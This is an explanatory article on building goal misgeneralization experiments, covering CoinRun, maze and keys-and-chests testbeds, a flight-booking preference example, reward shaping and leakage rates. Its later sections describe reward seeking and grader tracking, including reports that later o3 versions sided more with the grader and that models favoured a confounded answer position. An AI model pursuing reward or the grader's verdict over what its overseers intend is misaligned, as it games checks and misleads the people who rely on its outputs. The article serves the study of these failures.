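# Designing experiments that underspecify the intended goal

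## What these experiments are and how one is built

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system, placed in a new situation, keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. To study it, researchers deliberately train a system where the intended goal and a proxy goal earn about the same reward, so that training gives little or no reason to prefer either. Then they change the situation so that the two goals call for different behaviour, and observe which one the system pursues. Most of the evidence comes from small video games and mazes, where the researcher controls every object on the screen and can easily run thousands of tests.

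*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces the failure to feedback that is correct but leaves the goal underspecified, meaning that several goals fit everything the system saw in training. The better-known problem is a badly written reward, which a system can exploit to score well while doing something its designers dislike. A system that misgeneralizes instead scores badly, in the new situation, on the reward used to train it.

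### Agents, rewards and levels

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings and picks an action; the designer's reward function then turns what happened into a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. In most of the experiments described here, the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a game screen. One playthrough is an episode, and training adjusts the network to raise the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for slightly less:

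return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.999, a coin worth 10 adds about 9.5 to the return if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry.

An agent that trains on a single maze can memorize the route. Researchers therefore use procedurally generated environments, in which a program builds each level, such as a single maze layout, from a random number. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes this setup. It defines an environment as a set of possible levels together with rules for the effects of actions. The training and test distributions set how often each level appears in training and in testing, and any difference between them is a distribution shift.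 A goal is a reward function, defined separately from the environment, so researchers can compute the same policy's return on the same levels under both the intended goal and the proxy.

Training also involves chance. The training seed is the random number that sets a run's starting weights and the order of its levels, and two runs that differ only in this number can end with different policies. (The number used to generate a level is also called a seed, but it is separate.) One trained agent is therefore a sample of one, however many test episodes it plays.

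### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a later version, in which stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie between the two, and the generator varies the number and type of platform sections and the placement of crates and obstacles. An episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 points in the version that Shah and colleagues used.

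In every standard level, then, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end require the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this coincidence in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely when it led to a better return than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. A run took about 30 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. To test the agent, they generated new levels with the coin at a random place the character could reach.

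The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes collected the coin, but apparently by accident, since Shah and colleagues later found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

This test changes both the layouts and the coin's position, but the moved coin is much more likely to have caused the failure. An agent that could not handle unfamiliar layouts would die or get stuck, and this one crossed them competently. Koch and colleagues also found that the failure became rarer when they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. The result does not depend on one algorithm, since Shah and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the experiment with a different training method, V-MPO, and a network with a memory for earlier frames. They averaged over 10 training seeds,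 with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. The experiment has become the textbook case of goal misgeneralization, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used it to explain the problem to policymakers in the second International AI Safety Report.

### Where the design came from

Researchers proposed these experiments before there were any results. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested training an agent on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end, then testing it on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might fail to navigate at all, go to the end as intended, or navigate competently to the arrow. Hubinger wanted to demonstrate the last outcome. The same year Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels have many chests and few keys, so an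 agent that simply gathers keys will run into enough chests to do well. Test levels have many keys and few chests. Gathering keys, the proxy in Barnett's maze, is a means to the intended goal, whereas Hubinger's arrow is a landmark that shares the goal's location during training.

Koch and colleagues built versions of both, alongside CoinRun, and reported them in 2021 as failures of "objective robustness". In their maze, a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. This reverses the roles in Hubinger's version, since the cheese is the intended goal and the corner is the proxy. In the keys-and-chests levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, even though there were twice as many keys as chests and half were therefore useless. In 2022 they published a revised version, with Lauro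 Langosco now first author, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues and added tests, including a CoinRun level whose end wall the agent could walk through. Shah and colleagues' paper, from the same year, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In one of its cases, a language model that had seen ten examples of sums with two unknowns asked the user a needless question before answering a sum with no unknowns.

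### Two prerequisites, and why they are not enough

Koch and colleagues describe the conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to produce skills that still work when the situation changes. There must also be a proxy that roughly tracks the intended reward in training but diverges from it in the test.

Training levels need to be diverse because agents that train on too few tend to memorize sequences of moves. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels of the same kind. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did substantially worse on the new levels than on the training ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. If an experimenter moves the coin for an agent that has memorized its moves, the agent may well fall into a chasm, and the experimenter learns nothing about its goal.

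The proxy must score well in training but lead to different behavior from the intended goal at test. If running to the end of the level had regularly reduced reward in training, the algorithm would have pushed the policy away from doing so, leaving no proxy to find. At test, an observer could not tell an agent pursuing the coin from one pursuing the far wall if the coin still lay at the end of every level. The proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly in training. Keys earn nothing by themselves, so an agent that only collected keys would fall short of the best possible return even in the training levels. It is enough that collecting keys and occasionally opening a chest scores well.

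Both conditions can hold and the agent may still go for the coin, because they establish only that training leaves open which goal it learns. The outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at one solution rather than another when several fit the data equally well. The theory also shows only that misgeneralization is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it, and shows that training under it may produce goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a misgeneralizing policy can exist among the nearly optimal ones, and deliberately leave out any model of inductive bias that would predict how likely training is to find it.

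Experiments with coloured shapes have given opposite results about whether agents follow colour or shape. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the star almost every time, following colour rather than shape. In a similar but much larger experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach particular coloured shapes, some on one object and some on two in succession. It then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs with 100 episodes per pair. Among the agents trained on a single object, shape usually mattered more than colour. The mazes, the drawings of the objects and the amount of training all differed between the two studies, and any of these could account for the reversal. If an experiment meets both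 prerequisites and the agent still does the intended thing, the result is therefore evidence about which goal that network and training method favour, and not necessarily a sign that the experiment was badly built.

### What counts as a positive result

Not every bad score after a distribution shift is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues hold their own examples to three requirements:

- The system behaves well in the training situation and badly in the new one, without any further training in between.
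- It visibly retains clear capabilities in the new situation.
- One can attribute a goal to it there, meaning that there is some non-trivial task on which its behaviour earns a near-optimal score.

The researchers illustrate the difference with an agent in a three-dimensional world that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, because the agent behaved badly and showed neither competence nor a discernible goal. When they instead supplied a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. That case meets all three requirements.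 The agent also scored far below one acting at random. The distinction matters to researchers because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one.

CoinRun also meets the three requirements. The reward drops, but the agent still dodges obstacles and is close to optimal at reaching the end of the level. The requirement about goals is the loosest, because "reach the end", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" all describe the same run. It also doesn't require the network to contain anything like a stored goal. Shah and colleagues and Koch and colleagues both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does.

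Shah and colleagues' formal definition also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If the agent could not jump to a coin in the middle of a level, running past it would be a capability failure, even if it looked purposeful. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that a little extra training or prompting would bring the behaviour out.

### The decisions an experimenter faces

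Someone building such an experiment has to settle the following, roughly in this order, since each choice narrows the ones after it.

1. Declare the intended goal before training starts. A reward that fits both "get the coin" and "reach the end" cannot settle the matter afterwards.
2. Build training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy earn the same reward, and decide whether to let in a few levels where they do not.
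3. Choose the features that mark each goal, such as an object, a colour or a position, bearing in mind that the network may learn one of them far more readily.
4. Choose the change that will separate the goals, and alter as little else as possible.
5. Decide whether a test level will contain only the intended target or a separate object for each goal.
6. Plan the checks that will show whether the agent has kept its skills.
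7. Plan further tests to tell apart goals that would produce the same behaviour in the main test, such as moving right and reaching the wall.
8. Fix the outcome categories in advance, including one for episodes in which the agent reaches neither target, along with the number of training seeds.
9. Decide whether to pick the test levels by hand or have a program search for the ones that expose a proxy goal.

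## Which goal counts as intended when the reward fits several

It is easier to declare an intended goal than to say what makes it the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded a maze agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training fitted "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well, and it usually went to the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems", but the same run is a success if the agent is meant to collect yellow things.

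### Three possible grounds

One reason to call a goal intended is that the designers declared it before training. Otherwise they could wait for the result, name whichever goal the agent missed, and call any choice a failure. The declaration sets the standard for judging the test, but it isn't part of the evidence the agent learned from, so an agent that goes to the gem instead of the declared goal has not overlooked anything.

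The reward function may be a firmer basis for deciding which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues define it over all valid states and actions, including those that occur only in the test. They call this reward the "intended objective" and the one the agent appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". In CoinRun, the game's code rewards touching the coin wherever it is, so the intended objective is settled before anyone moves the coin. The reward function is a weaker guide when the test introduces new kinds of object. A programmer could make the maze reward touching "the goal object" or "anything yellow", and the two programs would give identical rewards in every training maze. Each program also assigns a definite reward to the gem, but that value may reflect what was convenient to code rather than what anyone intended.

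Sometimes the training rewards favour one goal, if only weakly. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent disappears. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, collected too many shields in 200-step episodes, even after they had destroyed the monsters. The case for apples as the intended goal rests partly on evidence these agents had, since they had earned points in training for apples and never for picking up shields. The maze agent, by contrast, had no evidence that favoured lines over yellow things.

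The last basis for calling a goal intended is how people would ordinarily understand the task. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends in restaurants, and that keeps booking restaurants when the user wants video calls. Most people would recognize that the assistant has the wrong goal without seeing the reward function.

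Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built a method in *CoinRun* in which a person chooses the intended goal. They first trained an agent on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person looks at an image typical of each hypothesis and picks the right one, which gives the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen hypothesis.

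Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple script that always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE agent that maximizes the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE agent with the human's choice | 71.7% |

"CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" describes the CoinRun challenge as solved, which is an overstatement because the agent misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Still, the experiment shows that the training reward had left out very little information. One bit was enough to identify the intended goal because the algorithm had narrowed the possibilities to two and people know what coins in a video game are for. Someone choosing between a red line and a yellow gem would have no such convention to go on.

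### Two bookings and two sets of preferences

Shah and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It gives every flight a score and books the one with the highest:

score = c × cost + s × stops + n × night

"Night" is 1 if any part of the journey is at night and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights, in the order [c, s, n], are [−1, −5, −3], so she prefers cheap flights, dislikes flying at night and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant is not given these weights, and searches for any weights that reproduce her choices.

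It has seen two of them. Each time Alice picked one flight out of three, and each choice implies that the chosen flight scores at least as high as the two she rejected. That gives four inequalities:

- 7c + n ≥ 4c + s + n
- 7c + n ≥ 8c + s
- 8c + n ≥ 5c + s + n
- 8c + n ≥ 7c + s

The first and third both simplify to s ≤ 3c, the second to s ≤ n − c and the fourth to s ≤ n + c. Alice's own weights satisfy them, since −5 is below −3, −2 and −4. So do the weights [1, −5, 2], for which the three limits are 3, 1 and 3. Someone with those weights would enjoy paying more and flying at night. The scores show that both sets of weights pick the same flight from each list:

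| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, chosen | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| List 1, rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| List 1, rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| List 2, chosen | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| List 2, rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| List 2, rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

Now suppose the assistant has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. The flights score −3 and −12 under Alice's weights, so she would take the daytime flight. They score 3 and 11 under the other weights, so an assistant that had learned those would book the night flight. In Shah and colleagues' own test case, the assistant also books the worst flight by Alice's standards.

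The ambiguity arises because Alice took the only non-stop flight both times. A dislike of stops alone could explain both choices, so they leave open whether she likes or dislikes expense and night flights. More lists with a single non-stop flight would not settle this, because a strong enough dislike of stops would explain those choices too. One list with two non-stop daytime flights, costing 3 and 9, would help. If Alice took the cheaper one, then 3c ≥ 9c, so c cannot be positive and [1, −5, 2] is ruled out.

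In this example the intended goal is a matter of fact, because Alice has preferences whether or not the assistant has worked them out. Shah and colleagues also assume that someone could retune the assistant to act on those preferences by setting its weights directly, so booking the wrong flight is not a capability failure. If Alice had cared about something the score leaves out, such as the number of daytime flights in a journey, no choice of weights would have captured her preferences.

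### Which differences another environment can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The true reward is often unidentifiable, meaning that several rewards fit the behaviour, however much of it is available. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on this, and note that a similar problem arises when an agent learns from a reward that several features of its environment predict equally well. An experimenter needs to know whether behaviour in another environment would distinguish the candidate rewards.

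Different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. Doubling all of Alice's weights gives [−2, −10, −6], and someone with those weights would book the same flights. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that in a task without an end, adding a constant to every step's reward raises the value of all actions equally and leaves the policy unchanged. This does not hold for games that end. In CoinRun, collecting the coin ends the episode, and an extra point per step would be worth about 632 points over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. The best policy would then be to stay alive and avoid the coin, which is worth only 10.

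A less obvious case is potential shaping. Give each situation x a number Φ(x), called its potential, and at every step add γ times the next situation's potential minus the current one's. Over an episode these additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … = −Φ(x₀)

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies in every level as long as the potential is zero once the episode ends. The shaping terms then cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting situation, which the agent can't influence. Suppose the potential in CoinRun were the distance covered to the right. The agent would gain points by moving right and lose them by moving back or when the episode ended. The best policy would still be to fetch the coin wherever it was, even though the reward would appear to include the proxy goal. Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, and it can change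 which policy training finds, but this kind of shaping does not change which goal the reward specifies.

Other differences stay hidden only because of the environments used in training. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study environments that share the same features and the same true reward, a weighted sum of those features. Human feedback in an environment amounts to comparing possible playthroughs, so it can constrain the weights only through the differences in feature totals that the environment allows. They prove that if a second environment allows differences in a direction the first does not, some wrong reward will fit all possible feedback from the first environment and fail in the second.

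CoinRun fits this description if the two features are touching the coin and reaching the end. In a standard level, a playthrough does both or neither, so no number of standard levels can distinguish a reward of 10 for the coin, a reward of 10 for the end and a reward of 5 for each. If the coin is halfway along the level, one playthrough can touch the coin without reaching the end and another can reach the end without touching the coin. The three rewards rank these two playthroughs differently.

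Larian and colleagues also compare two small grid worlds with the same white and grey cells in different layouts. Every reward that fits the optimal behaviour in the first world also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit it in the second don't fit it in the first. A teacher who wants a learner to acquire the right reward should therefore teach in the first world. Someone designing a goal misgeneralization experiment would instead train in the second and test in the first.

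For trained agents, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines goal-environment ambiguity as two goals having the same set of optimal policies in every training distribution. This definition also covers harmless differences, such as one reward being double the other. The theorem on misgeneralization therefore also requires that, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for the second goal does very badly by the first. Together, the two conditions pick out differences that don't show up in training but can be found by testing.

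The definition is stricter than the experiments require. It excludes the keys-and-chests levels because their proxy was imperfect even in training, yet the agents still collected more keys than they needed. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally throughout training, which real agents only approximate.

### An underspecified reward and a wrong one

So far the reward has been correct for the situations it covered. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the reward is wrong, using a scheme that Ortega and colleagues proposed in 2018. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the reward they use, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. The reward is wrong if the design objective differs from the ideal one, and the system has misgeneralized if the revealed objective differs from the design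 objective.

One check is to work out what reward the behaviour seen in the new situation would have received under the training reward. In CoinRun, one can run the code, which gives no reward for going past the coin. When people supply the reward, the answer may be much harder to find.

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is a disputed case. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, the goal of always giving an informative answer would have fitted the feedback just as well as the intended goal of doing so only when the question was harmless. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might well have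 preferred the advice on stealing. In that case, the model was doing what its feedback rewarded. One InstructGPT author guessed that the raters would have disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. An experimenter who relies on human raters could avoid this uncertainty by asking the same raters, under the same instructions, to score examples of the test behaviour before training starts.

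*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a case in which even this check would mislead. An agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, the reward is wrong, and a fully capable agent will learn to predict the engineer's verdict, mistakes included. If all the engineer's marks in training are right, the reward fits two goals, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". These goals lead to different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer would still mark an agent with the second goal as right, because both would give the same wrong answer. The designers therefore cannot use the reward in the new situation to define the intended goal, and have to appeal to whether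 the code is in fact correct.

### Reward itself as a candidate goal

Predicting the engineer's verdict is one form of a more general goal, doing whatever earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI treat this goal as the same kind of problem as CoinRun, in which a model produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons. They argue that tracking the grader, meaning whatever scores a model's outputs during training, reliably earns high reward "under almost any reward function".

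No training set can rule out the goal of doing whatever is rewarded, because no added level can lower the reward of an agent that pursues this goal and correctly works out what is rewarded. More varied training, the usual remedy for an underspecified goal, removes only proxies that sometimes lose reward. For example, a designer can discourage "run to the right" by adding levels where running right misses the coin and so earns less reward.

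The standard CoinRun test could not detect a reward-seeking agent either. The game still rewards the agent for reaching the coin after someone moves it, so a reward-seeking agent that knew this would fetch the coin just as intended. To distinguish a reward seeker from an agent with the intended goal, an experimenter needs the system to believe that its grader rewards one thing while its designers or users want another. Højmark and colleagues created such beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, and the later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

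Several researchers have tried to explain when training would favour this goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. The toy model in *Physics of RL* quantifies this idea. In the model, reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

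*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, adding variety to remove narrow proxies could make reward seeking, a broader proxy, more likely. The Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every training run has this effect.

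The argument applies mainly to systems that can represent how people grade them, such as language models, and does not describe all the agents in the smaller experiments. For example, Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent kept following a misleading partner despite repeated penalties, which a competent reward-seeker would not have done.

### Testbeds where nobody intended anything

One could object that some of these experiments have no intended goal for the agent to miss. Nobody needs a maze agent to reach a line, the reward code may treat the gem in whatever way was easiest to program, and people have no shared view of what the agent ought to do. Only the experimenter's declaration then makes one goal the intended one. A misgeneralization rate from such a maze depends entirely on that declaration, since declaring the other goal intended would turn every failure into a success.

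The objection to the word "failure" is sound, but the experiment still measures something. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, one can establish which goals the behaviour fits without knowing what anyone wanted. The intended goal matters only at the last step, when they decide whether to call the result misgeneralization. When an agent trained on a yellow line prefers a yellow gem to a red line, we learn how it generalizes, whichever object the designers had in mind. The same is true of Brown and Young's result that shape usually outweighed colour.

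The objection mostly doesn't apply to CoinRun, because the declared goal, the reward code and the usual understanding of the game all support treating the coin as the goal. In the flight example, Alice's preferences determine the intended goal. The objection is strongest when a test separates two visual features that nobody had reason to rank. In that case, a researcher can report that the agent followed colour over shape without calling it an error.

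## Building training levels where both goals earn the same reward

After declaring the intended goal, an experimenter has to build training levels in which pursuing the proxy earns the same reward as pursuing that goal. This is easy in a single level, but a program generates thousands or millions of them, and the two goals may earn different rewards in some without anyone noticing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues precisely define these levels. They also prove that a training set can contain a few of them and still allow for an agent that pursues the proxy.

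The running example is a mouse in a maze. The intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.

### Levels that can and cannot discourage the proxy

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so a mouse that heads for the corner earns the full reward.

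A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies 20 steps from the mouse, away from the corner. With γ = 0.999, the best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C up to about 0.98. If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, where non-distinguishing means that pursuing the proxy loses no return. If C is larger, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some return but no more than C.

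The first definition requires policies that are best for the proxy to also be best for the intended goal, but it doesn't require the reverse. This is because the agent trains on the intended reward, so a level can push it away from the proxy only if pursuing the proxy there loses some of that reward.

If walls in a maze cut off the cheese but leave the corner open, every policy earns 0 under the intended goal. Policies that go to the corner therefore tie for best, so the level is non-distinguishing and training on it can't discourage corner-seeking. If the walls instead cut off the corner and leave the cheese open, the level is distinguishing, because every policy ties for best under the proxy, including those that lose reward under the intended goal by ignoring the cheese.

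Under the symmetric definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the maze with the unreachable cheese separates the goals because their sets of optimal policies differ. But this maze gives the agent no information about which goal to pursue. The one-way definition suits an experimenter better because it picks out the levels that could spoil the ambiguity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' full term for such a level is "possibly distinguishing", because the level penalizes some ways of pursuing the proxy but not all of them. In the maze with the unreachable corner, for example, a mouse that fetches the cheese whenever it can't get to the corner is also optimal for the proxy, and it loses no reward.

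### Why a few distinguishing levels may not matter

In the formal setup, each training level is C-distinguishing with probability α, called the leakage rate, and is otherwise non-distinguishing. Each test level is C-distinguishing with probability β, which is larger than α. An experimenter wants α close to 0 and β close to 1.

Training rarely finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume only that it ends with some policy whose average return is within a small amount, ε, of the best. Their Theorem 1 applies to returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

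- comes within ε of the best return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy in the test, and
- falls more than βC short of the best intended return in the test.

The proof builds this policy level by level, which is possible because the agent can see which maze it is in. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C. In every other level it pursues the proxy in any optimal way, which by definition loses nothing. No policy can lose more than 1 in a level, so the average losses are:

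training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

test loss > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC

Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that training stops within 0.02 of the best return. A corner-seeking mouse falls at most 0.01 short of the best return in training, so the training result doesn't rule it out. If 95% of test levels are distinguishing and C is 0.9, the same mouse falls more than 0.855 short in the test.

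Raising α to 0.05 would rule out this mouse, since it would lose more than 0.045 in training. A mouse that ignored the cheese in two-fifths of the distinguishing levels and fetched it in the rest would still pass, because it would lose at most 0.02. Real agents can also fail on only some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training setup on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese, and some agents had "blind spots", positions where they did badly although they coped with others.

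If α is exactly 0, the theorem holds even when ε is 0, so a perfect training algorithm could still produce a corner-seeking policy, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one. This makes α = 0 the simplest choice for a demonstration, and Langosco and colleagues used it in their main CoinRun and maze experiments.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of Langosco and colleagues' environments. In each one, the mouse moves up, down, left or right in a 13 × 13 grid, where every cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. Each environment has one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another for distinguishing levels. To get a leakage rate of 1%, the program uses the distinguishing generator 1% of the time.

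The non-distinguishing generator always puts the cheese in the top left corner, while the distinguishing one puts it in any open cell.

**Cheese on a dish.** The proxy is a dish whose position varies. The non-distinguishing generator puts the cheese and the dish together in a random open cell, while the distinguishing one places them independently. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to a separate dish never gets the cheese. The agent sees the maze as a stack of true-or-false grids. One grid marks the cheese and six mark the dish, which deliberately biases the agent towards the proxy.

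**Keys and chests.** The intended goal is again to open chests, and the proxy rewards collecting keys as well. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

In the keys-and-chests levels, the two goals earn only roughly the same reward. When keys are scarce, every key will open a chest, and collecting them a little too early only delays the reward. At γ = 0.999, a ten-step delay reduces a chest's value by about 1%. When there are ten keys and three chests, a mouse that gathers every key first makes long detours for seven keys it will never use.

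The maze generators are also approximate. They don't check whether the mouse can reach the cheese, and walls cut it off in about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner and about 7% of levels with the cheese placed at random. Random placement also occasionally puts the cheese in the corner. So a nominal leakage rate of 10% is really nearer 9%, and a test set drawn entirely from the distinguishing generator has a β of about 0.92. No agent can get a perfect score because some test levels are impossible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use agents trained only on distinguishing levels to show how high a score to expect.

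Brown and Young made their goals coincide without a second generator. Each training stage in their mazes has one kind of goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns 1 point, and any other step loses 0.1. Since the object's colour and shape never vary, "go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" earn the same reward in every maze. In some runs they added a distractor, a second object that has no effect on the reward but can remove the ambiguity. If the distractor were a red ring, an agent that followed colour alone would sometimes walk to the ring and lose points for the wasted steps, so the level would distinguish the goal from the colour proxy.

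The same construction works for language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question is in position A. The training data is all true, but choosing the correct answer and choosing A earn the same reward, and the trained models came to favour position A. Further training without the bias reversed the shift, though unevenly. The experimenter only needs to reorder the answers, and can check that α is 0 by counting.

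### How much leakage a testbed tolerates

Several experiments have varied how often, or how far, the target departs from its usual place in training, then tested the agents on levels where pursuing the two goals earns different rewards. The grid-world results are for domain randomization, the standard method, which draws every training level from one fixed distribution.

| Testbed | Variation in training | Result |
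|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin at a random place in 2% of levels | Misgeneralization much rarer, but not gone |
| CoinRun (Shah and colleagues) | Coin somewhere in the last 20% of every level | Agent collects coins anywhere |
| Maze I (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese in a top right region of size 1 to 16 | Agent relies on location until the region is quite large |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels | Misgeneralizes until the share is around 10% |
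| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels | Generalizes as intended from around 1% |
| Keys and chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels | Misgeneralizes until the share is around 10% |

The two CoinRun results involve very different amounts of leakage, though they look similar. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only one level in fifty, but it could then be anywhere the character could reach. Shah and colleagues moved it a short way in most levels. They placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a range that starts at 80% has three positions, and the coin would have been short of the end in about two-thirds of levels. "The last 20%" refers to how far the coin moved, not to the share of levels that distinguished the two goals.

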